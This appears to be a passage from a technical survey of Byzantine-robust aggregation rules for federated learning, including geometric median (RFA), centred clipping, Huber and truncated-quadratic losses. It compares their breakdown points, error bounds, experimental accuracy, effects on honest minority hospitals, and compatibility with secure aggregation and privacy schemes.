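The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half. Each source pulls the estimate toward its own report with equal strength. When the estimate is very far from all the honest reports, those reports lie in almost the same direction, so their pulls nearly add up. If the colluders are fewer than the honest sources, they can't balance that combined pull, and the estimate moves back. If the colluders are the majority, the honest sources can't balance their pull, and the colluders can move the estimate as far as they like.

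A breakdown point does not show how large the error can be before breakdown. Pillutla and colleagues cite a bound for colluders who hold a share θ of the total weight. The distance between the geometric median and the honest mean is at most

2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ)

times the distance from that mean to the farthest honest update. This factor is 2.7 when θ is 20 per cent, 6 at 40 per cent and 51 at 49 per cent. No choice of R can push the error past the bound, but the bound is loose when honest clients differ widely.

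### RFA, a geometric median that the server computes from sums

Pillutla and colleagues designed RFA for secure aggregation, in which the server learns only the sum or average of the clients' updates. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the usual method, where pairs of clients share random masks that cancel in the sum. For example, two clients with the values 3 and 5 might share the mask 40. The first adds it and sends 43, the second subtracts it and sends −35, and the server learns only that the total is 8.

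In RFA, the clients therefore compute their own distances. One pass works as follows:

1. The server sends the current estimate z to the clients.
2. Client k, whose share of the data is a(k), computes b(k) = a(k) / max(ν, distance from z to its own model). The small constant ν prevents division by zero.
3. The clients use secure aggregation to give the server the weighted mean, Σ b(k)·w(k) / Σ b(k), where w(k) is the client's model.
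4. The server takes this as the new estimate.

Pillutla and colleagues derive the two steps from a single objective. In the notation of truth discovery, with d(k) for the distance and r(k) for the part of the weight that depends on it, RFA minimises

½ Σ a(k) · (r(k) · d(k)² + 1/r(k))

The term 1/r(k) grows as the weight r(k) shrinks, which keeps the weights from all falling to zero, as CRH's exponential constraint does. The best r(k) for a fixed estimate is 1/d(k), and the best estimate for fixed weights is the weighted mean, so both steps minimise the same objective, unlike in RobustFed or in FedTruth with g = 1/p. The objective is also jointly convex in the estimate and the reciprocals of the weights, so the loop cannot settle at a poor local minimum.

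In their experiments, they set ν to 10⁻⁶ and stopped after three secure averages, because three to five passes usually gave a good estimate. This requires three times as much communication as FedAvg. Stopping early also weakens the guarantee, because the breakdown point applies to the exact geometric median. In the five-client example, three passes starting from the plain mean leave an error of 0.165R, which still grows with R. A server can reduce this risk by starting from a point that the attackers did not influence, such as the current global model.

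Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA on handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and on the lines of 628 roles in Shakespeare's plays. In the most severe attack, the corrupted devices chose their models so that the weighted mean became the negative of what it would otherwise have been. FedAvg diverged in nearly every case, while RFA converged. When devices instead trained on corrupted data, such as photographic negatives of the handwritten characters, RFA was more accurate than FedAvg with a linear model but about the same with neural networks.

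They also prove convergence for least-squares problems with identically distributed data. The theorem requires many devices in each round, because a random sample of devices can have a corrupted majority even when most devices overall are not corrupted. In one setting, with a quarter of the devices corrupted and over three million rounds, it requires about 700 devices per round.

The method assumes that corrupted devices follow the aggregation protocol, even if they send a bad model. A device that breaks the protocol could falsely report that its model is right next to the estimate. With ν at 10⁻⁶, its model would then get a million times the weight of one from an equally large device at distance 1. Pillutla and colleagues exclude such devices from their threat model and write that no rule built only from secure averages can withstand them.

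### Clipping and truncated losses

The geometric median gives every source the same pull, including honest sources whose small differences would be better averaged. Centred clipping treats nearby sources as the mean does and limits only distant ones. It subtracts the current estimate from each source's update, shortens any difference longer than a threshold τ to length τ, and moves the estimate by the average of the results. A source's pull therefore equals its distance from the estimate up to τ and stays at τ beyond that.

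The Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics, has the same effect. It is quadratic up to τ and linear beyond it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimising the Huber loss is equivalent to centred clipping and that both have a breakdown point of one half. RFA's lower limit ν also turns its sum of distances into a Huber loss with threshold ν.

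In truth discovery terms, a source has weight 1 if its distance d from the estimate is within the threshold τ, and weight τ/d if it is farther away. No source can gain unlimited weight by staying close to the estimate, but colluders beyond the threshold each keep a pull of τ at any distance. In the five-client example, the estimate settles at a distance x from the three honest clients, where their combined pull of 3x equals the two colluders' pull of 2τ. This gives x = 2τ/3, however large R is.

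Wang and colleagues call this error a bias and show that it grows with the share of attackers and with the differences between honest clients. In one example, ten honest points scatter around (0, 0) and nine attackers lie near (10, 10). The Huber estimate moves away from the honest mean even when it starts there. The bias can also accumulate over many rounds of training.

Their remedy is the truncated-quadratic loss (TQ), which is quadratic up to τ and flat beyond it. A source outside the threshold has no pull at all, so each weight is either 1 or 0. The threshold has to adapt to the estimate, because a small one could exclude every client when the estimate starts in a bad place. Wang and colleagues set

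τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (D² + V)

where δ is the share of attackers, D the distance from the estimate to the honest mean, and V the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. Since the server doesn't know the honest mean or V, it estimates them from the median and the typical deviation from it. In the five-client example, the first threshold is 0.49R, which includes the honest clients at 0.4R and excludes the colluders at 0.6R. The estimate then falls from 0.4R to 0.16R and 0.064R, and continues toward 0.

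The theory does not favour TQ over clipping. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for both, in which the squared error is at most κ times V, with

κ = 4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

This is 7.5 with 25 per cent attackers and 79 with 40 per cent.

The case for TQ comes from experiments. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues trained with 20 clients, giving each half of its data at random and the other half sorted by label. The table shows accuracy in per cent under the most damaging of six attacks for each rule:

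| Rule | 5 attackers | 6 attackers | 7 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQ | 95.0 | 93.4 | 91.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.1 | 86.8 | 57.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.9 | 75.4 | 31.7 |
| Krum (revised version) | 12.6 | 50.3 | 65.0 |
| RFA | 21.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Huber | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

RFA failed only under one attack, bit-flipping. Under the other five, its accuracy never fell below 89 per cent. The cause may be that the geometric median's error is bounded only by a multiple of the spread among honest clients' updates. When honest clients differ a lot, an error of that size can be larger than the honest mean itself and point the combined update in the wrong direction. Stopping too early is an unlikely cause, since the rule ran for ten passes. On CIFAR-10, with four attackers among 25 clients, RFA's lowest accuracy was 53 per cent and TQ's was 68 per cent.

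TQ did worse than Huber against seven attackers using ALIE, an attack in which malicious updates stay within the spread of honest ones. TQ reached 91.5 per cent and Huber reached 94.3. Truncation may hurt here because it gives full weight to an attacker inside the threshold and none to an unusual honest client outside it.

### What honest minorities lose

In the five-client calculation, the updates do not show whether the two clients at R are colluding. They could be two hospitals with unusual patients, and a rule that moves the estimate to 0 would discard their contribution as completely as it would discard that of colluders.

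*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that no weighting function can avoid this. It calls a rule robust to f attackers if the squared error is at most a constant κ times the spread of the honest updates, whichever clients are honest. Suppose six of ten hospitals send 0 and four send 1. A rule that is robust to four attackers must return 0, because the six might be the only honest hospitals, and their updates have zero spread, which allows no error. If all ten are honest, the correct average is 0.4, so the rule is off by 0.4.

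The squared error is then 0.16 and the spread is 0.24, so κ must be at least 2/3 even though nobody attacked. In general, a rule designed for f′ attackers when only f are present has

κ ≥ f′ / (n − f − f′)

for n clients. Preparing for one attacker instead of four would lower this minimum from 2/3 to 1/9 when all ten are honest. Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the number of attackers weakens the guarantees for Huber and TQ. In their experiments, however, TQ remained about as accurate when they assumed the largest number it can tolerate.

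The logarithmic rule would settle at about 0.33 in the hospital example, much closer to the honest average of 0.4. Its weakness against colluders therefore comes with a benefit for honest minorities. To resist colluders and keep that benefit, the server needs evidence other than the distances in a single round, such as trusted data or a client's history.

The minority that loses influence can be a large hospital. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* trained a model on skin-lesion images from six centres, the largest of which held 53 per cent of the data. With equal weights and no attackers, the geometric median left that centre with 43 per cent of its nominal one-sixth share of influence, because its updates were farthest from the consensus. The smallest centre gained influence, and accuracy on its patients rose from 77 to 91 per cent, but accuracy over all images fell from 49.6 to 44.2 per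 cent.

Weighting by data size, as RFA does, restores the large centre's influence but in this case gives it too much. The geometric median breaks down at half of the total *weight*, and this centre had more than half. Even without attackers, its update became the result, and the other five centres had practically no influence. They gained almost nothing from taking part, since leaving the federation lowered accuracy on their own patients by at most 0.7 points.

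When the dominant centre attacked, the weighted geometric median lost 34.1 points. Repeating the training without that centre showed that 14.6 of those points were due to the loss of its honest data and the other 19.5 to the attack. With equal weights, the attack itself caused a loss of only 3.3 points.

Centred clipping with equal weights reduced performance least when nobody attacked. It stayed within 0.2 points of equal-weight FedAvg on the skin images and on a breast-cancer data set, and did 2.5 points better on heart disease. This fits its design, which limits but doesn't eliminate the influence of a hospital whose update is far from the centre.

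Accuracy averaged across hospitals can hide losses at particular ones. In the heart-disease test, one attacker sent updates one standard deviation from the honest mean. The accuracy of the worst-served honest hospital fell by 8.6 points under the geometric median and 9.5 under the coordinate-wise median, but by only 0.3 under FedAvg.

### Weighting sources without seeing their reports

Apart from RFA, the federated methods in the comparison require the server to read each client's update. *FORTA* (2025) notes that a server must see the updates to find the bad ones, but privacy requires that it not see them. *CQSA* (2026) lists Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust as incompatible with secure aggregation for this reason.

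Researchers on truth discovery worked on this problem before it reached federated learning. *LPTD* (2018) runs the loop on encrypted readings from connected devices, using a nearby "fog" server and a cloud server:

1. The cloud chooses random starting values for the estimated truths and sends them out.
2. Each device computes its total distance from these values, encrypts it and sends it to the fog server.
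3. The two servers together recover the logarithm of the summed distances, disguise it with random numbers and return it to the devices.
4. Each device sends its encrypted weight and its encrypted weighted readings.
5. The servers combine these into new estimated truths, and the loop repeats.

As in RFA, the devices measure their own distances. Encryption hides false distances as well as true ones, so a dishonest device could give itself a high weight unless another mechanism checks the calculation.

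Alternatively, each source can add random noise to its data before reporting it. This is local differential privacy, which limits what anyone can infer about a person from the report. *Towards Differentially Private Truth Discovery for Crowd Sensing Systems* (2018) adopts it because encryption is difficult to deploy with many participants. Truth discovery suits this approach because it gives less weight to sources whose noise happens to be large. In *FLARE*, Younesi and colleagues likewise have clients clip their updates and add noise before the server computes reputations. But an attacker can leave out the noise. Its reports could then lie closer to the consensus than those of honest sources, which would earn it weight under any rule that rewards closeness.

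Other schemes let servers compare updates without reading them. In *FORTA* and related work, the server uses distances between pairs of clients to find outliers and combines only the selected updates. Many such protocols represent the updates as whole numbers in a limited range. Widening the range reduces the risk of errors when the server reconstructs the result, but requires more computation.

*PVBRF-ID* (2026), designed for detecting intrusions in oilfield networks, splits each site's update between two servers. The servers learn which sites passed the checks and the sum of the accepted updates, but neither server alone can recover an individual update. Every accepted update must have a length below a limit B, so f malicious sites can move the sum by at most f·B. This limit works much like clipping and does not require the servers to rank sites by reliability. The security arguments are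 proof sketches that treat some cryptographic steps as ideal.

Some schemes also let clients check that the server combined the updates correctly, and complicated rules take a lot of computation to check. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) avoids the median for this reason. After filtering the clients, it gives each remaining one the weight 1/(1 − c), where c is the similarity between its model and a reference model. This is single-pass inverse-distance weighting, with 1 − c as the distance. If c is cosine similarity, 1 − c is roughly proportional to the square of the angle between the two models when that angle is small, so the rule behaves like inverse squared distance. A client with a similarity of 0.9999 would count as much as a hundred clients at 0.99, and an attacker who can predict the reference model could use this to dominate the average.
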